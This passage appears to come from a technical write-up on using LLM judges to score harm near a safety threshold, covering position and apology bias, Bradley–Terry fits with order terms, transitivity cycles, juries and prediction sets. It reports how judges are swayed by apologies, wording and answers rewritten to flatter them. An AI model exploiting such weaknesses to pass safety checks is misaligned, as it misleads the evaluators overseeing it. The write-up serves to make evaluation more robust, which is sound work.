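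*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders multiplies small gaps in quality by about 1 − D², where D is how often the judge picks the first of two equal outputs minus how often it picks the second. For a judge that picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.8, so small gaps shrink to about 36% of their size. Across 15 real judges, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured compression on a logarithmic scale. After averaging, Llama-4-Scout's verdicts responded to differences in quality only 54% as strongly as they did after a proper correction for position. The median judge kept 93%, so the loss was small for most judges.

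Compression is often harmless in triage because it doesn't change which of two outputs scores higher, and anchors correct for it much as they do for a change of unit. It matters if the evaluator pools verdicts from judges with different biases.

A biased judge also provides less information per verdict. If two outputs are equal and the judge picks the first one 90% of the time, the information per verdict, P(1−P), is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the evaluator needs nearly three times as many comparisons for the same standard error. Correcting for the bias does not recover the lost information. One judge in Liu and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs, which makes it close to useless for comparisons.

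### When can an evaluator fit the order term?

Fitting γ together with the scores avoids the compression, but only if the verdicts contain enough information to separate the two. Suppose every comparison puts a new output first and an anchor second. Adding 1 to the score of every new output and subtracting 1 from γ then leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the verdicts are not enough to determine whether the new outputs are more harmful or merely in the favoured position.

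Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding this. If the comparisons connect all the outputs, γ is identifiable as long as at least one pair appears in both orders. One pair would give a very imprecise estimate, so in practice an evaluator should present many pairs in both orders.

A single γ also applies the same correction to every pair. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias depends on the task and is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. In triage, a borderline output and an anchor near the threshold are close in harm, so an evaluator who estimated γ mostly from easy pairs would probably correct the difficult ones too little.

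Nor can an evaluator safely borrow γ from somebody else's task. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted order terms for judges of news summaries, and three of its judges also appear in Xu and colleagues' results:

| Judge | Factual answers (Xu and colleagues) | News summaries (*BayesJudge*) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −2.35 |

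The two models aren't identical, so small differences mean little, but Haiku went from no visible position bias to a very strong one. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times.

The safest design is to show every pair equally often in both orders and to fit γ as well. Liu and colleagues prove that with balanced orders, leaving out a small order effect altogether shifts the fitted scores only very slightly, so a somewhat wrong γ does little damage. In their reanalysis of four datasets, a separate order term for each judge reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. On one of the datasets it also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, in line with human votes. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends a Bradley–Terry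 model with an order term over average win rates. (Position bias can also produce cycles, a subject for the next section.)

### Why an apology is harder to correct

The order term works because the same output can come first in one comparison and second in the next. An apology at the start of an answer is there in every comparison. Let x be 1 for outputs that apologise and 0 for the rest, and let c be the effect of an apology on the judge. The verdicts then depend only on the sum

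$$\theta_i + c\,x_i$$

Let c be the amount that apologetic wording adds to an output's harm score in the judge's eyes. Subtracting 1 from c and adding 1 to the harm score of every apologetic output leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this for another feature, wordiness, on 48 sets of verdicts. The comparisons contained no information about the corresponding c, and collecting 26 times as many didn't help.

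Software that uses regularisation will still return an estimate of c. That estimate depends on the assumption that the feature is unrelated to the true scores, which is often false for harm. Models tend to apologise when they refuse a request, so apologetic answers are safer on average. A correction based on this assumption would treat some of that difference as bias and score genuine refusals as more harmful than they are.

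An evaluator can measure c properly by showing the judge two versions of the same output that differ only in the feature. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) did this for safety, using 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Eleven LLM judges, run at temperature 0, chose the safer answer in a pair or called it a tie.

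Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had each judge compare an answer with a copy of itself that began with an apology. The correct verdict is a tie, because the apology removes none of the content. They measured the net win rate, which is 100% if the judge always calls the apologetic copy safer and −100% if it always calls that copy less safe. In a more realistic test, they used answers from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's answers, and recorded how far that model's win rate moved. They also ran both tests for position, where a positive number means the judge favoured the first answer.

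| Judge | Apology, same answer (net win rate, %) | Position, same answer (net win rate, %) | Apology, two models (shift in points) | Position, two models (shift in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 64 | 12 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −36 | −8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 0 | 1 | −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
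| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −1 | 4 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −11 | 10 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 5 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 1 | 12 | −23 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer (the paper gives its net win rate as 98%). The apology mattered much less with answers from two models, but it still moved nine of the eleven win rates by more than 2 points. Position, by contrast, mattered more when the answers differed. Most judges called two identical answers a tie, but the order of different answers moved win rates by up to about 30 points. Invented citations mostly counted against an answer, while longer wording and a friendly closing line made little difference in the realistic test.

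Borderline cases probably fall between the two tests. An output and an anchor of similar harm have different texts, but they differ less in harm than a typical pair does, so an apology can more easily decide the judge's verdict.

A judge's rate of agreement with human annotators doesn't show whether apologies sway its verdicts. Command R Plus, the judge least affected by the apology, agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time, which tied for the lowest rate. GPT-4o mini agreed 69% of the time. If most of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will agree with the labels quite often. A set of anchors should therefore include some harmful outputs that apologise and some harmless ones that don't.

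### What juries repaired

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. One jury contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller models. For the third, they deliberately chose Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. This combined Sonnet's bias towards the second answer with Llama's roughly equal bias towards the first.

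This third jury was the most robust in both tests and greatly reduced the influence of irrelevant features, but it remained sensitive to apologies and position. The judges' position biases pointed in both directions, so they can cancel in a vote. But nine of the eleven judges preferred the apologetic copy, so most judges on a typical jury make the same mistake. All three juries agreed with people 70% or 71% of the time, about as often as the best single judge.

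Those judges are old, and newer ones may do better. In Xu and colleagues' tests, five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured wordy answers so strongly that they misidentified the best five. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the right five every time, but GPT-5.1 was tested on only three sets of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The safety evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant text around an answer barely changed the absolute verdicts of most of its eight safety judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. However, it changed the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 much more than rerunning the same test did, and repeating the question didn't fix the problem.

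### Are absolute ratings more robust?

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared pairwise verdicts with absolute ratings, using Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B as judges. They first recorded which answer the judge preferred in each pair from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Another model then rewrote the rejected answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its factual content, and the judge decided again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise verdicts and in 9% with absolute ratings. Position bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because each pairwise verdict combined both orders of the answers.

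This is a serious argument against pairwise verdicts, though slightly weaker than it looks, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same rating will rarely change its ratings, even if it judges poorly. On a different set of answers that followed their instructions equally well, absolute ratings tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise verdicts tied only 2% to 7% of the time. Ties were correct for those answers, but a tie between two outputs that differ slightly in harm would hide the difference.

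In another experiment, the researchers took answers that broke one or more formatting instructions and made them more assertive. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially for the milder violations, while the accuracy of absolute ratings stayed about the same, which shows that the ratings weren't merely insensitive. None of these tests covered harm, but anyone who wants to use pairwise verdicts for borderline cases should first run the same experiment on harmful outputs.

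*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that absolute ratings also show position bias, as they depend on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores.

### Asking the same question fifty times

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how much of a verdict is chance by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, from coding to ethics. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The figure was only 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15.

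A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat majority 95% of the time. The easier tasks needed only three, but for the harder ones even 50 weren't enough. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced flips to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also saw verdicts change at temperature 0, up to 5.7% of them for GPT-4 Turbo. They attribute the changes partly to how servers batch requests, which introduces tiny numerical differences that can change a close verdict.

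Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across repeats, so some of the flips are due to position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would appear to choose at random in this experiment. Repeating the question in a fixed order hides position bias instead. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which used Gemini 3 Pro to compare edited videos, found that the judge gave the same verdict in 83% to 87% of reruns with the same order, but win rates changed dramatically when the order changed. The researchers then fixed the order and took the majority verdict of three runs, which makes the verdicts more consistent but doesn't reduce the bias.

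The judges in Yagubyan's experiment also picked winners where their own ratings hardly differed. The average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can create differences that don't exist. That may be right, but the ratings may instead have missed real differences. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left the ratings little room to differ, and comparisons sometimes recover information that coarse ratings hide. The experiment had no human labels, and only those could settle which explanation is correct.

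When two outputs are equally harmful, a judge that picks the winner at random distorts a Bradley–Terry fit very little, because over many repeats the wins even out and the fitted gap is close to zero. A judge that consistently prefers one of them distorts it more. An evaluator therefore shouldn't reduce the repeats to a majority vote before fitting, because results of 6 to 5 and 11 to 0 would both count as one win, and the fit would lose the information it needs to estimate distances. It is better to enter all the verdicts, with about half in each presentation order, and to spread them over several anchors.

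### Why a ranking of models can survive a bad judge

Despite these faults, LLM judges can produce very good leaderboards, as Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better*. They took five benchmarks with known correct answers, had LLM judges compare the answers of 10 to 27 models without seeing the solutions, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which the judge itself was right only 4.9% of the time, but even there 80% of model pairs were in the right order. Results with gpt-oss-120b and o3 were similar on average, and they also tested phi-4 and gemma-3-27b.

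In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had little basis for choosing between them. Superficial features then had a large influence, including "echo", where a model keeps repeating itself after its final answer. When Remeli and Hardt added echo to the first answer in pairs that were both right or both wrong, o3's preference for that answer fell from 65% to 29%. Echo had no clear effect when one answer was right and the other wrong.

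A simple model shows why the ranking survives. Suppose the judge misreads each output by some fixed amount, with a typical size of s_b, and adds random noise of typical size s_e to every comparison. After m comparisons, the squared error in one output's score is roughly

$$s_b^2 + \frac{s_e^2}{m}$$

More comparisons shrink only the second part. If the typical misreading is 1 unit, the error stays at about 1 unit however often the evaluator asks. The score of a whole model is closer to an average over its answers to n prompts, for which the squared error is

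$$\frac{1}{n}\left(s_b^2 + \frac{s_e^2}{m}\right)$$

With 500 prompts, misreadings of 1 unit add an error of only about 0.04 to a model's average score, because some make the model look better and others make it look worse, so the judge can be wrong about many answers and still rank the models correctly.

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's reruns, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the win rates moved by only 0.5%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports larger changes in absolute verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, so at least about a quarter of those answers must have changed label. The rankings of the six models were much steadier.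 On average, switching from one prompt to another changed the order of only 5% or 6% of the pairs of models.

Most of the variation came from copyright, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Some wordings were stricter than others. A uniform change in strictness cancels out in pairwise verdicts, so comparisons might have been less sensitive to it, though Zhang didn't test them. Rewording can still change pairwise verdicts, as in Yagubyan's experiment, where a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority winner in 5 of 20 cases.

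Averaging over prompts helps only if the judge's misreadings are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. If one model begins every answer with an apology, the judge will make the same mistake about all of them, and averaging over 500 prompts won't remove it. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for style barely changed their rankings, but nobody had optimised those answers to please the judge. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive tone, those models climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking but much less in the ranking based on absolute ratings.

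Someone deciding about answer C in the lock-picking example has only one output, so they can't average over several. To reduce a fixed misreading, the evaluator has to get a different reading of the answer, for instance by rewording the question or adding a different judge. Even then, any error that all the judges share will remain.

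## Transitivity: when pairwise verdicts do not fit one order

A safety threshold only makes sense if outputs can be ordered by harm, but an LLM judge's pairwise verdicts don't always fit a single order. In a cycle, the judge calls output A more harmful than B, B more harmful than C, and C more harmful than A. Any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of these verdicts.

The Bradley–Terry algorithm still produces scores for A, B and C when their pairwise verdicts form a cycle, so an evaluator needs to know how many cycles ordinary noise would produce and what a real misfit would look like.

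### Four conditions on the probabilities

Because judges are noisy, the useful conditions concern probabilities and not single verdicts. Suppose a judge calls A more harmful than B 70% of the time and B more harmful than C 60% of the time. Each condition restricts how often the judge should call A more harmful than C:

| Condition | Requirement for A against C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
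| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the other two rates | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the other two rates | at least 70% |
| Additivity | the log-odds add up | exactly 78% |

Additivity is the Bradley–Terry condition. If p is the chance that the first output beats the second, it requires

$$\ln\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

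Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so Bradley–Terry requires odds of 7/3 × 3/2 = 7/2, or a rate of about 78%. A rate of 45% would break all four conditions, 55% would satisfy only weak transitivity, and 65% would satisfy weak and moderate transitivity. A rate of 72% would satisfy all three forms of stochastic transitivity but still break Bradley–Terry.

Strong transitivity can fail even when every output has a definite place on one scale. Suppose A, B and C have harm scores of 2, 1 and 0, but A is ambiguous, so the judge's impressions of it vary more. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the judge rates A more harmful than B 69% of the time, B more harmful than C 92% of the time, and A more harmful than C 83% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 92%. Noise of this kind never violates moderate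 transitivity, so a failure of the moderate or weak condition is stronger evidence that the outputs don't fit on one scale.

Additivity can also fail in the other direction. A judge might prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time. Its preferences are weak for small differences and nearly certain for large ones, which seems sensible. But with equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts 75%, 75% and 90%, and matches none of the observed rates. The fitted gap between A and C also depends on which pairs the evaluator compares. It is 1.69 if A and C are each compared only with B, 2.94 if they are compared only with each other, and 2.20 if all three pairs are compared. An output could therefore get one score from distant anchors and another from nearby ones.

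*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits a set of preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which scores can't. In its three-item example, neighbouring items are one unit apart in the linear part. A cyclic part smaller than 0.5 leaves strong transitivity intact, and only one larger than 2 produces a cycle. Looking for cycles will therefore miss many violations of additivity.

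### A perfect cycle looks like a three-way tie

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 of 100 comparisons. Each output then wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, 70 against one opponent and 30 against the other. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each output's expected wins equal its actual wins, so all three scores are equal.

Three equally harmful outputs that win 50 of 100 comparisons against each other get the same three scores as the cycle. They also get the same standard errors, because those depend on the fitted probabilities and the number of comparisons, which are identical in both cases. Only the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted wins, differ between the two cases. They are zero for the ties and 20 wins per pair for the cycle.

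The standard error for a count out of 100 is 5 wins, so a difference of 20 is four standard errors and chance is not a plausible explanation. With 10 comparisons per pair and the same 70% rates, a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.03. That is fair evidence if the evaluator tests a single triple chosen in advance, but an evaluator who tests hundreds of triples will find many such results by chance.

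### Why one cycle proves little

Cycles also appear when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In the worked example from the section on fitting, A beats B with probability 0.70, B beats C with probability 0.70, and A beats C with probability 0.845. If the judge gives one independent verdict per pair, the chance of each possible cycle is

$$P(A \to B \to C \to A) = 0.70 \times 0.70 \times 0.155 = 0.076$$

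$$P(A \to C \to B \to A) = 0.845 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.076$$

where the arrow means "beats". About 15% of triples of verdicts therefore form a cycle, although the judge's probabilities follow one scale perfectly. For three equally harmful outputs the figure rises to 25%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction. The ratio of the two probabilities is the product of the odds around the loop, which is 1 exactly when the log-odds add up, as the model requires. For the judge with rates of 70%, 70% and 95%, cycles in one direction are 3.5 times as common as in the other, and for the perfect 70% cycle the ratio is almost 13. So evidence against the model has to come from repeated verdicts that favour one direction, or equivalently from residuals too large to be due to chance.

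Repeating identical prompts at temperature 0 doesn't provide this evidence. Presentation order can also create a cycle by itself. Suppose three outputs are identical and the evaluator shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. A judge that picks the first output 90% of the time will produce a cycle 73% of the time. An evaluator should therefore balance the orders, include the order term in the fit, and vary the wording before concluding that a single scale can't fit the verdicts.

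Detecting misfit also requires comparisons that form a closed loop. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove that residuals can't reveal any misfit if the comparisons form a tree, a network with no loops. For example, if each new output is compared only with a single anchor, the model can match every observed win rate exactly, whether or not the judge is consistent. Comparing each new output with at least two anchors that have also been compared with each other avoids this. In Singh and Davidov's simulations, residual-based tests were much better at detecting misfit than the classical method of counting cycles. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops another test of whether a set of comparisons fits the model.

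### Do repeated verdicts break the model?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the one needed. Seven open-weight models compared every pair in sets of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings of the system prompt. They had to pick the funnier joke, the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit.

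For each triple, the researchers measured how far the win rate between the top and bottom items fell short of strong transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with the average in verdicts simulated from a single scale, and repeated the test for each wording and order. The real shortfall was larger every time, and the difference was statistically significant. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points across models. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which hardly matters in practice.

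Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single order could produce these results, which is a little too strong. Their simulations assume that the noise is equally large for every item, and unequal noise also breaks strong transitivity. One of their examples is harder to attribute to noise. The model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Independent noise around one order, however large, can't make such a cycle persist, though this is one triple out of 19,600.

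They suggest that each LLM mixes several internally consistent orders, and a statistical model built on that idea often predicted unseen pairs better than Bradley–Terry. Several criteria of harm could have a similar effect, as the next section explains. Some of the inconsistency came from confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to rank Denver third among the cities in some of its verdicts and 41st in most others. Strong transitivity failed in 13.8% of the triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7% of all triples.

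### Cycles among chatbot answers

The best-known measurements of cycles are less demanding. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025; not the Xu team that fitted order terms) used answers from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot quality. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which of two answers was better. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the judge gave to each answer.

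One test of transitivity counts a win probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counts broken ties as violations along with cycles. For instance, if A ties with B and B ties with C, A should tie with C. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a similar definition. But a broken tie can be consistent with a single scale. If A is 0.08 log-odds units above B, and B is 0.08 above C, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 52% chance against B, B a 52% chance against C, and A a 54% chance against C. The first two count as ties and the third as a win, so the test finds a violation even when a judge fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

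Xu and colleagues also report the rates without the tie band. The difference is large:

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best one clearly ahead | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Worst one clearly behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
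| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Broken ties therefore account for most of the violations behind the much-quoted figures of 3.98% and 8.45%. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's violations still rise from 2 instructions to 23 as the models get closer in quality. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this rise, since outputs close in quality produce more cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites another study in which ties accounted for 85–90% of transitivity violations and more capable judges were not steadily more consistent.

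A low cycle rate does not show that a judge is good. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, but it would be useless for safety. On more than 96% of the instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. Yet without the tie band it produced cycles in at most 2% of cases, far below the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided its verdicts once the effect of position had averaged out.

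### Position bias and round robins

When the three models being compared were similar, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity 68 times, and in 67 of those cases at least one verdict had changed with the order of the answers. Violations occurred on 11% of the instructions with an order-dependent verdict, and on only 1 of the 217 without one. Violations are therefore strongly linked to position bias, but position may not have caused them, because nearly equal answers make both problems more likely.

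Asking GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, to compare the answers in both orders reduced its transitivity violations by 17% to 44% compared with showing them in a random order. The reduction was smallest for the most similar models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, asking in both orders slightly increased violations, apparently because averaging turned many verdicts that had depended on the order into near-ties.

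Changing the prompt helped less. A checklist of criteria reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations from 68 to 64. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning made its verdicts less dependent on presentation order but raised violations to 153. An evaluator who adds written reasoning to reduce position bias should therefore check the cycle rate again.

When verdicts were averaged over all the instructions, the 20 models formed no cycles. Xu and colleagues found one only after they switched to a single verdict per pair in a random order. Their main example of a remaining problem is that GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus. They call this a subtle violation of transitivity because the Bradley–Terry model predicts 68% for the last pair. The result violates additivity but satisfies strong transitivity, which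 requires only that the last figure be at least 68%. With 805 instructions, the discrepancy is about one and a half standard errors if each instruction counts as one independent verdict, so it could also be chance.

Small inconsistencies still matter if every model is compared with only one opponent. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline, and when the researchers tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A round robin, which compares every pair of models, does not depend on the choice of baseline. Using a round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models both rankings put in the same order, rose from 0.821 to 0.863.

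Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length had already raised the Kendall correlation from 0.632 to 0.821, a much bigger gain, so cycles were not the main problem with that ranking. Comparing a new output with several anchors is useful in triage because its score against a single anchor may depend heavily on which one the evaluator picked.

### How surprising are cycles in half of all documents?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked at single documents instead of whole models. Four LLM judges compared every pair of eight machine-written summaries for each of 30 news articles, judging coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Overall, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one, depending on the judge and the criterion. Gupta and Kumar argue that low averages hide widespread inconsistency.

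Eight summaries make 56 triples, however, so even a low rate of cycles per triple can leave many documents with at least one. On coherence, Llama 3.1 70B had cycles in 0.8% of triples and 33% of documents. If cycles occurred independently, that rate would produce at least one in 36% of documents. On fluency, the same judge had cycles in 3.3% of triples and 67% of documents, compared with an expected 85%. In all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, fewer documents had a cycle than independence would predict.

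Independence isn't quite the right benchmark, since one odd verdict between distant summaries can create several cycles at once. The Bradley–Terry model itself gives a better one. Suppose eight outputs are evenly spaced and an exact Bradley–Terry judge gives one verdict per pair:

| | Triples that form a cycle | Documents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, neighbours 1 unit apart | 3.3% | 69% |
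| Llama 3.1 70B, fluency | 3.3% | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry, neighbours 1.5 units apart | 1.1% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, relevance | 1.1% | 37% |

The match is closer than one would expect with only 30 documents, but it shows that cycles in a third or two thirds of documents are not evidence against the model. A noisy judge with one consistent scale would produce about that many.

Gupta and Kumar are right that the average can hide bad cases. For Mistral Small 3.1 on coherence, half the documents had no cycles, but one had 17. Eight outputs can produce at most 20 cycles, and coin flips would produce 14 on average, so the judge's choices on that document were no more orderly than guesses. The write-up doesn't mention swapping the order of the outputs, so position bias may have contributed.

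Cycle rates vary more between judges than between criteria. They range from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral when averaged over criteria, but only from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency when averaged over judges. This doesn't support the paper's argument that both of its measures show the criterion matters more than the judge.

### Consistent within a run, stable between runs

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, summarise cycles with a coefficient that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

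$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{\text{number of cycles}}{\text{largest possible number of cycles}}$$

A value of 1 means no cycles. The Mistral document with 17 cycles out of a possible 20 has a value of 0.15.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that if evenly spaced outputs follow the Bradley–Terry model, nearly all cycles come from close neighbours. Adding more outputs at the same spacing makes the cycle rate fall rapidly, because most new triples contain outputs that are far apart. When they had three small language models decide which homeless households and emergency patients should have priority, the cycle rate stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. They describe this pattern as qualitatively different from Bradley–Terry.

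The comparison is not a fair test of the model. In the proof, each added output makes the scale longer, but in the experiment, the researchers drew larger random samples from the same pool of cases, which fills the scale more densely without extending it. The expected cycle rate in a random sample is the same at every sample size, even for a perfect Bradley–Terry judge. Checking whether the cycles involve cases far apart in the ranking would be more informative, because noise should hardly ever produce cycles there.

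Their distinction between consistency and stability is more useful. A judge that picked a random ranking for each run and followed it throughout would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be worthless. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets they used, but Qwen gave the most similar rankings when they repeated the procedure, so an evaluator should check both consistency and stability.

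### Removing cycles

If cycles are errors, one response is to remove them. Gupta and Kumar tried a method that finds the smallest set of verdicts whose reversal removes every cycle, then ranks the outputs by the resulting verdicts. They used it to rank the eight summarisation systems for coherence and compared the results with human rankings. Relative to Bradley–Terry, agreement improved for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. Each change amounts to one pair of systems swapping places. The method makes the verdicts consistent, but it cannot identify which verdict in a cycle was wrong.

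Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, remove cycles from a judge's training data instead. They first had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare many answers to each question in both orders. They then looked for clusters in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any answer to any other, re-ranked the answers inside each cluster by their wins, and discarded verdicts that contradicted the new order, which left about 80% of the data. When a small model trained on the remaining data judged answers, 50.5% of them fell in such clusters, against 64.3% for one trained on all the data. Discarding a random 20% had little effect, so it mattered which verdicts were discarded.

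Those percentages measure the share of answers that belong to a cluster, not the rate of cycles. The figure for Qwen2.5-Max was 68%, but a pair counts as a tie if its verdict flips with the order in which the answers are shown, and a few ties can pull many answers into one cluster even if most of the verdicts among them agree. More importantly, a large drop in inconsistency raised agreement with human annotators only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

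*Who can we trust?* lists other approaches, such as combining the rankings of several judges or refining the preferences to make them transitive. These may well help produce a tidy ranking, but in safety decisions, removing the inconsistencies hides the evaluator's best clue that something is wrong with a particular verdict.

### Prediction sets

Gupta and Kumar's second measure uses absolute ratings. A judge rates each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers compare half of its ratings with human ones to find an error margin that covers, say, 90% of cases. For a new summary, the prediction set contains every rating within that margin of the judge's own. If the new summaries resemble the old ones, the set will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time on average, but not necessarily for difficult summaries.

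The average set contained about 3 of the 5 ratings for relevance and almost all 5 for fluency and consistency. Errors tended to be larger when sets were wider, with a correlation of 0.58 across all judges and criteria. Within single criteria, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34, so much of the overall correlation comes from differences between criteria.

For a given judge and criterion, every summary gets the same margin, so the width of its set depends only on the judge's rating. With a margin of 2, a rating of 3 always gives the set from 1 to 5, and a rating of 5 gives the set from 3 to 5, because the scale ends there. Gupta and Kumar interpret the width as a sign of how difficult a document is, partly because different judges tend to give wide sets to the same documents, but judges that agree on ratings will also tend to agree on widths.

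For harm ratings, an evaluator could pass or fail an output only if the output's whole set lies on one side of the threshold. Because the margin is the same for every output, this amounts to two cutoffs on the judge's rating. This is a reasonable way to choose the cutoffs, but it can't identify which outputs with the same rating are unusually difficult.

### Cycles near a safety threshold

Many cycles don't affect a safety decision. If three sets of nerve agent instructions form a cycle, but each clearly beats every anchor near the threshold, all three fail regardless of their order. Single cycles are common close to the threshold because the outputs there are similar, and these cycles add little information beyond the standard errors.

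A persistent cycle that includes anchors from both sides is more serious. Suppose an evaluator has frozen two anchors at −0.42 and 0.42, where people passed the lower one and failed the higher one. Outputs X and Y each have 100 comparisons with each anchor, in balanced orders:

| Output | Wins against the passed anchor | Wins against the failed anchor | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
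| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.14 |
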